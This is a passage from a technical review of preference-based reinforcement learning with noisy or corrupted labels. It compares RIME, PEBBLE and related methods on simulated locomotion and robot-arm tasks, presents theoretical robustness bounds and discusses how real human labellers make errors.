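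More data can also fail to recover the correct ranking when the majority is right about every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their total wins. B wins 128 of every 200 comparisons it appears in and A wins 120, so the model ranks B first, even with unlimited data.

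Uniform flips can cause a similar reversal if some pairs are rarely compared. When an otherwise perfect teacher reverses 30% of its labels, every pair shows a 70:30 split, and the model fits a reward gap of 0.85 whatever the true gap is. Take four clips, W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst. Comparisons of X with Y and of Y with Z together imply that X is 1.7 above Z, while direct comparisons put W only 0.85 above Z. If W and X are compared less than about 30% as often as each of the other three pairs, the model ranks X above W. Building the true error rate into the predicted probabilities prevents this. Christiano and colleagues built in an assumed rate in the same way.

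### Doubling the labels

Cheng and colleagues measured how much extra labels help RIME and PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher. They first raised the error rate while keeping the number of labels fixed, then doubled the number of labels at error rates of 20% and 30%. They ran each setting five times. The table orders the results by n(1 − 2ε)², which estimates how many error-free labels would be equivalent to n labels with error rate ε. Walker scores are returns, and Button Press scores are success rates in percent.

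| Task | Labels | Error rate | Equivalent labels | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 30% | 80 | 493 ± 91 | 230 ± 172 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 741 ± 139 | 431 ± 157 |
| Walker | 500 | 20% | 180 | 806 ± 162 | 490 ± 252 |
| Walker | 500 | 10% | 320 | 909 ± 132 | 749 ± 123 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 894 ± 80 | 656 ± 158 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 30% | 1,600 | 39 ± 34 | 18 ± 25 |
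| Button Press | 20,000 | 30% | 3,200 | 80 ± 28 | 22 ± 14 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 | 92 ± 16 | 22 ± 15 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 93 ± 11 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 20% | 7,200 | 93 ± 14 | 26 ± 36 |

With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's score falls from 909 to 806 to 493 as the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Doubling the labels at the 30% error rate raises the score to 741.

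The formula predicts RIME's results surprisingly well. RIME's scores rise with the number of equivalent labels on both tasks, apart from small drops at the highest label counts that could be due to chance. The same holds on Quadruped, where RIME scored 117, 301, 400, 484 and 477 with 320, 640, 720, 1,280 and 1,440 equivalent labels, respectively.

PEBBLE's results fit the formula on Walker but not on Button Press. On Button Press, 20,000 labels with 20% errors should be slightly more useful than 10,000 labels with 10% errors, but PEBBLE's success rate was 26% with the larger set and 93% with the smaller one. Doubling the labels at 30% errors added 4 percentage points to PEBBLE's success rate and 41 to RIME's. On Quadruped, it added 40 to PEBBLE's return and 184 to RIME's. This is probably because PEBBLE memorises wrong labels individually, so doubling the number of labels doubles the number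 of errors it learns, and the correct labels don't outweigh them.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that adding preference data appeared to hurt performance when some labels were wrong. This harm may be easy to miss if the learned reward is checked only on the behaviour used to train it. A reward trained with labelling errors was closer to the true reward on that behaviour than one trained without them, but further away on the behaviour the agent later produced.

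### Where RIME stops recovering

Cheng and colleagues also raised the error rate above 30% and gave RIME up to ten times its usual number of labels. The table shows average returns over five runs. A dash means they didn't report the combination.

| Task | Labels | 35% errors | 40% errors | 45% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 647 | 498 | 164 | – |
| Walker | 5,000 | – | 501 | 211 | 145 |
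| Walker | 10,000 | – | 555 | 313 | 217 |
| Cheetah | 1,000 | 404 | 247 | – | – |
| Cheetah | 5,000 | 440 | 347 | – | – |
| Cheetah | 10,000 | 504 | 393 | – | – |

They judge that RIME fails at 45% errors on Walker and at 40% on Cheetah, even with ten times as many labels. The last column, with a 50% error rate, is a useful baseline because its labels contain no information. The agent still scores 145 to 217 on Walker there, so RIME's score of 164 at 45% errors is no better than what it gets from random labels.

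A shortage of information explains only part of the failure. At 40% errors, 10,000 labels are equivalent to 400 error-free ones. RIME scored only 555 on Walker with these labels, although it scored about 900 at lower error rates with the equivalent of 320 to 360 error-free labels. On Cheetah, it did slightly worse with 10,000 labels at 40% errors than with 1,000 at 35%.

RIME's filter is a plausible cause of this limit, because it drops many of the labels that would correct a bad reward model. When nearly half of the first labels are wrong, the reward model may start out so bad that more labels of the same quality wouldn't fix it. The limit is therefore specific to RIME, not general to PbRL. TREND, which uses demonstrations as well as preference labels, succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks with 40% of its labels wrong.

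### Reading the published scores

RIME's main results understate how much errors lower scores, because the number of labels rises with the error rate. With more labels from 20% errors upwards, RIME scores 909, 894 and 741 on Walker at 10%, 20% and 30% errors, a drop of 168 points. With 500 labels at every error rate, the drop is 416 points.

The label budget increases most on Hammer, from 20,000 labels at 10% errors to 80,000 at 30%. These two budgets are equivalent by the formula, and RIME's success rates of 47% and 58.5% are similar given how much the runs vary. With 20,000 labels at 30% errors, RIME succeeded 1.8% of the time. A person would need 67 to 111 hours to answer 80,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each. PEBBLE did no better with the larger budget, succeeding 16% of the time with 20,000 labels and 9% with 80,000.

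Small differences between methods also mean little. A standard deviation of 150 points is typical for Walker, so with five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 95 points. A gap should be close to 200 points to count as good evidence, or about 130 with ten runs.

Tuning can inflate scores too, because if several settings are equally good, the one with the luckiest runs looks best. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME's settings on Walker with 30% errors, which is also one of the conditions in their main test.

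### Two sets of RIME scores

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME independently and shows how much such results can vary. The test used 1,000 labels on Walker and 4,000 on Quadruped at every error rate. Cheng and colleagues used the same numbers at error rates of 20% and above, but half as many at 10%.

| Error rate | Walker, original | Walker, repeated | Quadruped, original | Quadruped, repeated |
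|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 909 ± 132 | 848 ± 99 | 484 ± 166 | 575 ± 270 |
| 20% | 894 ± 80 | 633 ± 153 | 477 ± 152 | 328 ± 168 |
| 30% | 741 ± 139 | 363 ± 177 | 301 ± 184 | 313 ± 194 |
| 40% | 498 | 120 ± 104 | – | 102 ± 25 |

The Quadruped scores agree within the variation between runs. On Walker, the two studies are close at 10% errors but differ by 261 points at 20% and by 378 at 30%. The repeated runs also fail at a lower error rate, since their score of 120 at 40% errors is below the original study's scores with coin-flip labels.

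The listed setups show no obvious reason for the difference in RIME's results. Both studies used 100 labels per session on Walker, a session every 20,000 steps, 9,000 steps of exploration, the same learning rate and five runs. PEBBLE's scores on Walker were also compatible. With 1,000 labels, it scored 656 at 20% errors and 431 at 30% in the original study, and 563 and 535 in the new one. A difference in the task or the teacher would probably have changed PEBBLE's results too, so the cause more likely lies in how RIME ran.

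The two studies may have chosen pairs differently. Cheng and colleagues always used disagreement sampling, while the new study's description lists four rules its program can use. RIME's filter might be more sensitive to this choice than PEBBLE is. Lucky tuning could explain only a little of the gap, because picking the best of four equally good settings would raise the original average by about 60 points. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, RIME's advantage over PEBBLE on Walker at high error rates depends on one study's runs, whereas two studies support its advantage on Quadruped.

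### Guarantees against an adversary

Theorists often assume that an adversary chooses which comparisons to corrupt. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the adversary sees the whole dataset and may change any share ε of it, including both the recorded behaviour and the labels. The proposed defence, trimmed maximum likelihood, resembles the small-loss rule. It keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that best fit the current reward, refits the reward to them, and repeats until the fit barely improves.

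The strongest guarantee concerns the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible one. With enough data, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3 + \sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\;\varepsilon$$

multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, d is the number of features that describe a step, and ξ measures how well the comparisons cover all the ways in which behaviour can differ. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, and it assumes that rewards and state changes are linear in the features.

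This bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, so more data can't reduce it to zero. If only a small share of the comparisons show how to recover from a stumble, the adversary can reverse all of them, and the majority label for recovery stays wrong however large the dataset grows. Uniform flips at the same rate would spread over all the comparisons and leave most of the recovery comparisons correct.

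With weaker assumptions about coverage, the gap shrinks more slowly as the data get cleaner. Reducing the corrupted share by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, cuts the strongest bound by a factor of only about 40, because the slowly growing factor in it more than doubles. The two weaker bounds depend on the square root and the fourth root of ε, so they fall by factors of 10 and about 3. None of these bounds gives a useful number for the simulated robots, because an episode of 1,000 steps makes H³ a billion, while the highest possible return on Walker is 1,000.

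More recent work covers agents that collect comparisons as they learn. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M teachers who all label one comparison in each of K episodes. They allow each teacher's answer probabilities to differ from the ideal ones by a total of ω over all episodes. Their algorithm's regret, the total return it loses compared with the best policy, grows as

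$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

Adding teachers reduces the first term but not the second, and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either. Treating all the labels as reliable can raise the loss to as much as ω√K. For 10,000 episodes, four teachers and ω = 50, ignoring constants, their formula gives a loss of 100, compared with up to 5,000 when all the labels are treated as reliable.

This theory's bound is pessimistic for uniform flips. If an otherwise perfect teacher reverses 10% of its answers, its probabilities are off by 0.1 in every episode, so ω is 0.1K and the bound on loss per episode never shrinks, even though majority voting could correct these errors. The bound must cover the worst pattern of deviations of that total size, and uniform flips are among the mildest.

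Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, count reversed labels directly. Their agent tries to improve the average return of its worst episodes, a share α of the total. Before each label arrives, the algorithm reduces the weight of comparisons about behaviour it knows little about, because a wrong label would do the most damage there. If an adversary reverses at most C labels, the main terms of the regret are proportional to

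$$\sqrt{K/\alpha} + \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

leaving out factors for the number of features and the shape of the preference model. Focusing on the worst 10% of episodes instead of the overall average multiplies the ordinary cost of learning by about 3, but the cost of each reversed label by 10.

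## Errors that depend on the behaviour being compared

Uniform flips are among the mildest errors a teacher can make, and errors chosen by an adversary are the worst. Real teachers probably fall somewhere in between. Someone comparing clips of two simulated robots is more likely to pick the wrong one when both robots walk almost identically than when one has fallen over. Li, Kethireddy and Das therefore let the chance of an error vary from pair to pair in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used such errors to compare RIME, which filters labels, with three algorithms that don't.

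### An error rate for every pair

Their noise function N(σ⁰, σ¹) is the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label for that particular pair. The teacher then prefers σ⁰ with probability

$$P_{\text{noisy}}[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = (1-N)\,P_{\text{true}}[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + N\,P_{\text{true}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

N depends on the clips through a feature map φ, which can select, for example, the whole clip or only the forces at the joints. In the experiments, an Oracle provides the true label, so a label is wrong with probability exactly N. The overall error rate ε is the average of N over all pairs.

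Older teachers fit the same formula. A constant N gives the Mistake teacher, and $N = 1/(1+e^{|R_0-R_1|})$ gives the Stoc teacher with β = 1. The new teachers differ in what makes a pair difficult.

**Similar clips.** The first failing is confusing two clips that look alike. The noise function falls with the distance between them, for example

$$N = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\lVert \phi(\sigma^0) - \phi(\sigma^1) \rVert^2}\right)$$

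One version measures the distance between the raw clips, each a list of 1,500 numbers on Walker. The other measures the distance between summaries of the clips produced by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress its input into a short vector (256 numbers on Walker) and rebuild the input from it. Two clips of the same gait, half a stride out of step, are far apart by the first measure but may be close by the second.

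**Large torques.** Big differences in the forces at the joints can make movement look unstable, which may mislead a person about how good it is. Let Δ be the average size of the torques in σ⁰ minus the average size in σ¹. Then

$$N = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta \log(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

where the sigmoid turns any number into a probability and β sets the strength of the effect. A cap on the number of reversals per batch controls the error rate. The formula has an odd consequence. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, the teacher errs with probability 2/3, but if the same two clips arrive in the opposite order, Δ is −1 and the probability is 1/3. The paper's general definition assumes that order makes no difference, so this variant breaks it.

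**Pairs on which the reward model is unsure.** Li and colleagues reason that pairs that are hard for the model are often hard for the teacher too. With $\hat R$ for a clip's total predicted reward,

$$N = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat R(\sigma^0) - \hat R(\sigma^1)| < \text{threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The desired error rate determines the threshold. At a rate of 20%, the teacher reverses the 20% of labels for which the two predictions are closest.

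**Hybrids.** The last group combines the model's uncertainty with one of the other features:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{score}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The distance hybrid and the VAE hybrid use α = 0.5. For the torque hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and chose a different one, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, for most combinations of task and error rate. If they chose the values that hurt RIME most, the torque hybrid looks more harmful in their results than it would with a typical α.

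An adversarial variant reverses the labels whose wrong version best fits the current reward model, so RIME's filter should be least likely to catch them. This variant needs access to the true reward.

Some of these teachers make more errors on difficult pairs than the people they imitate would. Someone who can't tell two clips apart would guess, and so be wrong half the time. The uncertainty-based teacher is wrong every time below its threshold, and the similarity formula also gives an error probability of N = 1 for the closest clips. A person who made errors only by guessing would have to find 80% of the pairs indistinguishable to reach an error rate of 40%.

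### Why close pairs defeat a loss-based filter

RIME's filter works only if wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones. Suppose the model scores the better clip d higher than the other. A correct label then has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, and a reversed label has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{d})$. The difference is d, so it approaches zero as the predicted scores approach each other.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker. The table applies that value to reversed labels at five gaps.

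| Predicted gap d | Loss if correct | Loss if reversed | RIME's action on the reversed label | Unavoidable chance of misjudging a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | Keep | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.91 | Keep | 40% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | Drop | 27% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | Drop | 12% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | Drop | 2% |

The last column comes from a theorem in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026). The theorem assumes that a teacher chooses by the Bradley–Terry model and that each label is then reversed with probability one half. Even a program that knows the true reward will misjudge whether a label was reversed with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where d is the true reward gap. Identifying every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps of order ln n, which is about 7 for 1,000 labels. An Oracle's labels are not random,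 so a program that knew the true reward could spot every reversal. But RIME has only a learned reward, and its estimates are least reliable on close pairs.

Uniform errors fall on pairs with gaps of all sizes, so a filter can at least catch those on pairs with large gaps. Uncertainty-based errors all fall on pairs with small gaps. Every label on these pairs is wrong, so training on them pushes the model towards the wrong order, with no correct labels to counteract it. The model then fits the wrong labels well, and a later correct label on a similar pair looks like an error.

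An error that is hard to detect may still be cheap. A reversed label changes the reward model's weights in the direction

$$P\;\nabla_\psi\big(\hat R_\psi(\sigma^{\text{worse}}) - \hat R_\psi(\sigma^{\text{better}})\big)$$

where P is the probability the model gives to the better clip. If the two clips are identical, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the label has no effect at all. If they are nearly identical, the effect is small, and so is the true difference in reward that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the mild results they saw with raw distance.

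This protection depends on the clips themselves being similar. The reward model may give equal totals to a crawl and a stumble even though they share few states. Reversing the label on such a pair shifts the predicted reward of two different behaviours, so uncertainty-based errors can be hard to detect and harmful. The protection also fails when a small physical difference matters a lot, such as when a robot arm's hammer stops a centimetre short of the nail.

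### RIME on the locomotion tasks

Li and colleagues ran RIME five times for each error type on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, at error rates from 10% to 40%. They kept the label budget the same at every rate. The table gives average returns at 10% and 30%.

| Errors | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
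| Similar clips, raw | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similar clips, VAE | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Large torques | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Model unsure | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| VAE hybrid | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Torque hybrid | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |

At 10% errors, 20 of the 24 combinations of task and error type (counting the adversarial one) scored below uniform noise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 15 of the 20 were within one standard deviation of the uniform runs and none of the differences reaches twice its standard error. The eight comparisons on each task also share the same five uniform runs, so if those runs happened to go well on Cheetah, all eight error types would look worse than uniform noise there. The number of combinations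 scoring below uniform noise fell to 11 at 20% errors, then rose to 18 at 30% and was 16 at 40%.

Individual results at higher error rates are much clearer. On Cheetah with 40% errors, RIME scored 309 with uniform noise, 270 when the errors fell on similar raw clips, 2 when they fell on pairs where the model was unsure, and 0.04 with the distance hybrid. The reward on this task is proportional to forward speed, so in the last two cases the robot hardly moved forward. This order matches the reasoning above that errors on similar clips do little more harm than uniform noise, while errors where the model is unsure do far more.

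A hybrid had the lowest return of all the error types, including the adversarial one, in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate. The torque hybrid was lowest in four of these, which may be partly because its α was tuned. The distance and VAE hybrids, whose α was fixed, were lowest in three each.

Walker is the exception to much of this. At 30% errors, RIME scored 625 with torque-based errors and 363 with uniform ones, a difference of nearly three times its standard error. This may be because clips with very different torques also tend to differ in reward. The model would then predict the preference between them with high confidence, and a reversed label would have a large loss, which is what RIME's filter uses. Li and colleagues suggest instead that RIME learns to recognise clips with large torques as unreliable, but this is less likely because the filter doesn't use torques. RIME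 also did better on Walker with VAE-based errors than with uniform ones at every rate except 40%, although the paper describes the VAE errors as significantly harder across tasks. A weak baseline may partly explain these results, since RIME's score of 363 with uniform errors is about half of what Cheng and colleagues had reported.

### Separating harmful errors from hidden ones

Li and colleagues call an error type harder to detect if RIME's return is lower with it than with uniform noise. They don't report which labels the filter kept, so a low return could mean that the filter missed more errors or that the errors it missed did more damage. Comparing RIME with PEBBLE, which has no filter, helps to distinguish these explanations. If an error type hurts RIME but not PEBBLE, the filter probably handles it badly.

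The torque-based errors on Walker show the reverse pattern. At a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored 209 with them and 535 with uniform noise, while RIME scored higher with the torque-based errors. These errors seem harmful to train on but easy to filter out. On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, PEBBLE scored 280 with the distance hybrid that stopped RIME entirely, slightly above its 234 with uniform noise. RUNE, which rewards exploration where its reward models disagree, scored 240.

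Li and colleagues also ran SURF, which adds labels generated by its own reward model. The next table shows each algorithm's returns averaged over the four error rates. The feature-dependent rows cover the seven error types in the previous table.

| Task and errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform | 491 | 522 | 488 | 320 |
| Walker, feature-dependent | 535 | 452 | 479 | 267 |
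| Cheetah, uniform | 497 | 480 | 510 | 252 |
| Cheetah, feature-dependent | 394 | 440 | 457 | 241 |
| Quadruped, uniform | 329 | 168 | 173 | 129 |
| Quadruped, feature-dependent | 267 | 173 | 165 | 171 |

According to the paper, RIME is not the best of the four algorithms in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The paper's final returns give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%. Across 32 settings per task, including the uniform ones, RIME had the highest average return in 6 on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 23 on Quadruped. Many of these rankings depend on small differences. For example, RUNE beat RIME by less than one point on Walker with the torque hybrid at 20%.

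Even the corrected percentages don't show that feature-dependent errors cause RIME to lose its lead, because in this study RIME also trailed PEBBLE on Walker with uniform noise and led only slightly on Cheetah. The change from the uniform row to the feature-dependent row is more informative. On Cheetah, RIME went from 17 points ahead of PEBBLE to 46 behind. On Quadruped, its lead shrank from 161 points to 94, though it still had the best average. On Walker, it went from 31 points behind to 83 ahead. The claim that a filter is worse than no filter under feature-dependent errors therefore holds for Cheetah, but not for locomotion in general.

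RUNE was the steadiest algorithm. Its average fell by less than 10 points on Walker and Quadruped when the errors became feature-dependent, and on Cheetah it had the highest return in half of the settings. This is surprising because RUNE had trailed PEBBLE on every task in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. In the new study, it also roughly matched PEBBLE with uniform errors, so the type of error can't explain its improvement relative to PEBBLE. SURF had the lowest return in 27 of the 32 Cheetah settings, which Li and colleagues attribute to its self-generated labels.

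Feature-dependent errors can lower PEBBLE's return too. The torque hybrid lowered it below the uniform score in 11 of 12 locomotion settings. For the other error types, the differences are irregular, and a type that lowers the score at one error rate often raises it at the next.

### The robot-arm tasks

The results are more consistent in the Meta-World experiments. For Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, Li and colleagues used the movement of the arm's hand instead of torque. They report RIME's results for fewer error types in these experiments. Excluding adversarial errors, RIME's return was below the uniform score in 33 of 36 settings when the errors depended on raw distance, the model's uncertainty or both, but in only 4 of 12 when they depended on hand movement.

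The table compares RIME with PEBBLE. Each cell gives RIME's return first and PEBBLE's second, averaged over the four error rates.

| Errors | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,805 / 954 | 1,684 / 305 | 2,509 / 1,248 |
| Large hand movements | 3,352 / 1,096 | 2,700 / 555 | 2,599 / 1,276 |
| Similar clips, raw | 1,901 / 1,326 | 1,070 / 468 | 1,007 / 1,281 |
| Model unsure | 1,732 / 1,102 | 1,124 / 400 | 1,273 / 1,345 |
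| Distance hybrid | 1,943 / 1,098 | 1,327 / 442 | 1,069 / 1,570 |

PEBBLE, which trains on every label, did at least as well with every type of feature-dependent error as with uniform noise. Errors on close pairs seem to have been slightly less harmful to it, as the argument about near-identical clips predicts. RIME lost between a fifth and three fifths of its return on the same errors. This suggests that on these tasks the errors do damage mostly because RIME's filter can no longer tell wrong labels from correct ones.

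When the errors fell on similar clips, RIME still scored well above PEBBLE on Button Press and Sweep Into, but it scored lower on Hammer. With 10% of Hammer labels reversed, RIME scored 4,058 under uniform noise and 1,378 when the errors fell on similar clips, a drop of more than four times its standard error. PEBBLE's score fell from 2,478 to 2,002. RIME may have done worse than PEBBLE, which doesn't filter labels, because RIME drops correct labels that contradict its reward model and keeps wrong ones that agree with it.

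RIME had the highest return in 45 of the 60 robot-arm settings that the four algorithms share. Ten of the 15 exceptions are on Hammer, and all ten involve errors that depend on similarity, uncertainty or both. With uniform or movement-based errors, RIME was best on all three tasks at every error rate. Its advantage under uniform noise therefore carries over to errors on clear pairs, but it shrinks when errors are concentrated on close pairs, and on Hammer it disappears.

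### Methods built for errors that vary between pairs

If the cause of the errors is known, the simplest remedy is to distrust the pairs it affects. Li and colleagues added this to RIME and tested it on Walker, with errors on pairs of similar clips. One version was given the error rate and dropped that fraction of the pairs, choosing the most similar. It consistently beat plain RIME. The other version was not given the error rate and always dropped the more similar half of the pairs. This helped at error rates of 30% and 40%, where losing correct labels does less harm than keeping wrong ones.

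The first version is closer to an upper limit than to a usable method, because a user would have to know both what confuses the teacher and how often. Li and colleagues set a distance threshold so that the intended share of labels would be wrong. If the teacher reverses the label of every pair closer than that threshold, dropping the same share of the closest pairs removes nearly all the errors and few correct labels. They acknowledge that knowing the error type is a strict assumption.

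An algorithm can also avoid asking about confusing pairs. *CLARIFY* (2025), a PbRL method, selects pairs that are easy to tell apart, whereas disagreement sampling selects uncertain pairs, on which reward models disagree. People could distinguish *CLARIFY*'s pairs more clearly than those chosen by disagreement sampling, so the method should reduce errors on similar clips. But the simulated teacher in *CLARIFY* skips close pairs instead of mislabelling them, so those tests don't show how well the method works when answers are wrong.

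Other methods estimate the probability of an error from the pair itself. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this for language models, with a component that uses the content of the two answers and the relation between them to predict how likely a label is to be reversed. In effect, it learns N instead of assuming it. However, a surprising label could be due to either a wrong reward or a high N, and the labels alone may not be enough to tell which. Luo and colleagues note that the method's statistical guarantee holds only if its model of the errors is correct.

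Their own method, RW-DPO, makes no assumption about what causes the errors. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Each comparison i receives a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of its label becomes

$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the teacher's answer. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label, so the method still depends on large disagreements to find errors.

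In simulations with a simple linear reward, Luo and colleagues compared random errors with errors that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With random errors, RW-DPO lowered the relative error of the estimated reward from 0.63 to 0.38, compared with 0.16 for training on correct labels. With feature-dependent errors, it lowered the relative error from 0.67 to 0.53, compared with 0.17 for correct labels. The method therefore removed 53% of the extra error caused by wrong labels in the first case and 28% in the second. When only clear pairs had reversed labels, it flagged 95% of the errors and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. RIME similarly did well when errors fell on pairs with large differences in torque or movement.

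The guarantee for RW-DPO requires a first fit that points in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues warn that a minority of feature-dependent errors can prevent this. If a teacher consistently marks down fast movement, for example, the first reward model may learn to penalise speed, and correct labels that favour speed will look unreliable. They used only random errors in their language-model experiments and tested no control tasks.

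## Labels from non-expert people and vision-language models

The errors discussed so far all came from programs, and each kind is a guess about how real teachers make mistakes. Studies of real teachers can test those guesses and show whether a method that works despite simulated errors also works despite real ones.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues ran a small trial of RIME with five students from fields unrelated to robotics. The students knew only the goal, to train Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, to do backflips. RIME and PEBBLE trained side by side for each student. When both algorithms needed labels, the researchers shuffled their pairs of clips together so the student couldn't tell which algorithm a pair came from. Each run used 100 labels, ten per session. The labelling took each student about five minutes, or at most three seconds per comparison.

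The students disagreed with an expert-written reward function on nearly 40% of the pairs. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This result would be hard to explain if the students' errors had been uniform. The formula for equivalent labels equates 100 labels with 40% uniform errors to about four error-free ones, and RIME failed on Cheetah at that error rate even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the students' labels almost certainly contained more information than labels with uniform errors at the same rate.

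However, five students and one task are weak evidence for RIME's lead over PEBBLE. The two algorithms also showed the students different clips. As an agent improves, its good clips stand out more from its bad ones, so RIME's pairs may have become easier to judge. Shuffling keeps the students from favouring one algorithm, but it doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty.

### Close pairs or a different standard

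One explanation is that the students erred mostly on close pairs, where wrong labels do little damage if the clips are nearly identical. If the students guessed on 80 of the 100 pairs, that would account for the error rate and still leave 20 correct labels on clear pairs. Both algorithms also used disagreement sampling, which tends to pick close pairs.

*S-EPOA* (2024), which introduces a PbRL method that avoids pairs of clips with similar true reward, gives direct evidence that people err on such pairs. In its experiment, people were told the goal, for example to run as fast as possible, and compared pairs of clips with different gaps in true reward. Their labels matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. People therefore err more like the Stoc teacher than like the Mistake teacher.

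The students may instead have judged by a different standard from the reward function's. If the function rewarded fast rotation and a student cared about a clean landing, the student's answers would count as errors even if they were careful and consistent. *Residual Reward Models* reports a similar result from a study with five volunteers. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both totals as a guide for ambiguous pairs.

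People agree more when the standard is concrete. *AlignDiff* (2023), which trains agents to match descriptions such as a walking speed, had three annotators judge the same clips of simulated robots. The annotators agreed well on most attributes, for which they had detailed guidelines, but less on how human the movement looked. Agreement on a task like "do a backflip" would probably fall somewhere in between.

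Instructions can also change the standard people use to compare clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), some people learned to compare clips by total reward and others by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each person then labelled 50 pairs. Training moved their labels significantly closer to the rule they had learned. Labels from people trained in regret also produced reward functions that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from the control group did. A measured error rate may therefore depend partly on what the researchers told the teachers.

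The evidence from *S-EPOA* fits both explanations, because a second consideration such as smoothness is most likely to decide the answer when the main one is nearly tied. Asking each student about the same pairs twice would help to distinguish the explanations, since guesses would often change and answers based on a different standard mostly would not. Cheng and colleagues don't report doing this.

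### Recency, skipping and ties

There is less evidence for B-Pref's other faults. Lee and colleagues based the Myopic teacher on the idea that people may remember the end of a clip best. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) makes a similar argument from the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Myopic models only the effect of the end. Someone influenced by peaks might reject a clip because of one bad stumble in the middle, which Myopic would partly discount.

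The same paper argues that when a person watches one clip after the other, the first may set the expectation for the second. The researchers therefore showed the two clips side by side, but they didn't measure the bias with or without this arrangement.

How often people skip a comparison or report a tie depends partly on the options the interface gives them. *PAWS* (2026) tested its method on 500 human comparisons for each of two robot-arm tasks, collected from ten people through an interface with no tie option. Anyone who saw no difference had to guess, so a label that would have been Equal became an error half the time. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* could report a tie but were told to avoid it.

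Results with simulated teachers can overstate or understate how well a method works with human labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced the reward model of that name, found that the methods compared with that model did better on some easy locomotion tasks with a simulated teacher than with people. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method's average score dropped significantly when simulated labels replaced human ones. Both papers conclude that simulated and human labels are not interchangeable.

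### RIME's filter on crowd-sourced labels

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test of filtering on human labels. They adapted RIME to offline learning, with a fixed set of comparisons, and called it RIME-offline. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the locomotion and maze tasks, and ten people the robot-arm tasks. The table gives average scores over five runs. Locomotion and maze scores are scaled so that expert behaviour gets about 100, and robot-arm scores are success rates in percent.

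| Tasks | Plain reward model | RIME-offline | One transformer | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (2 datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
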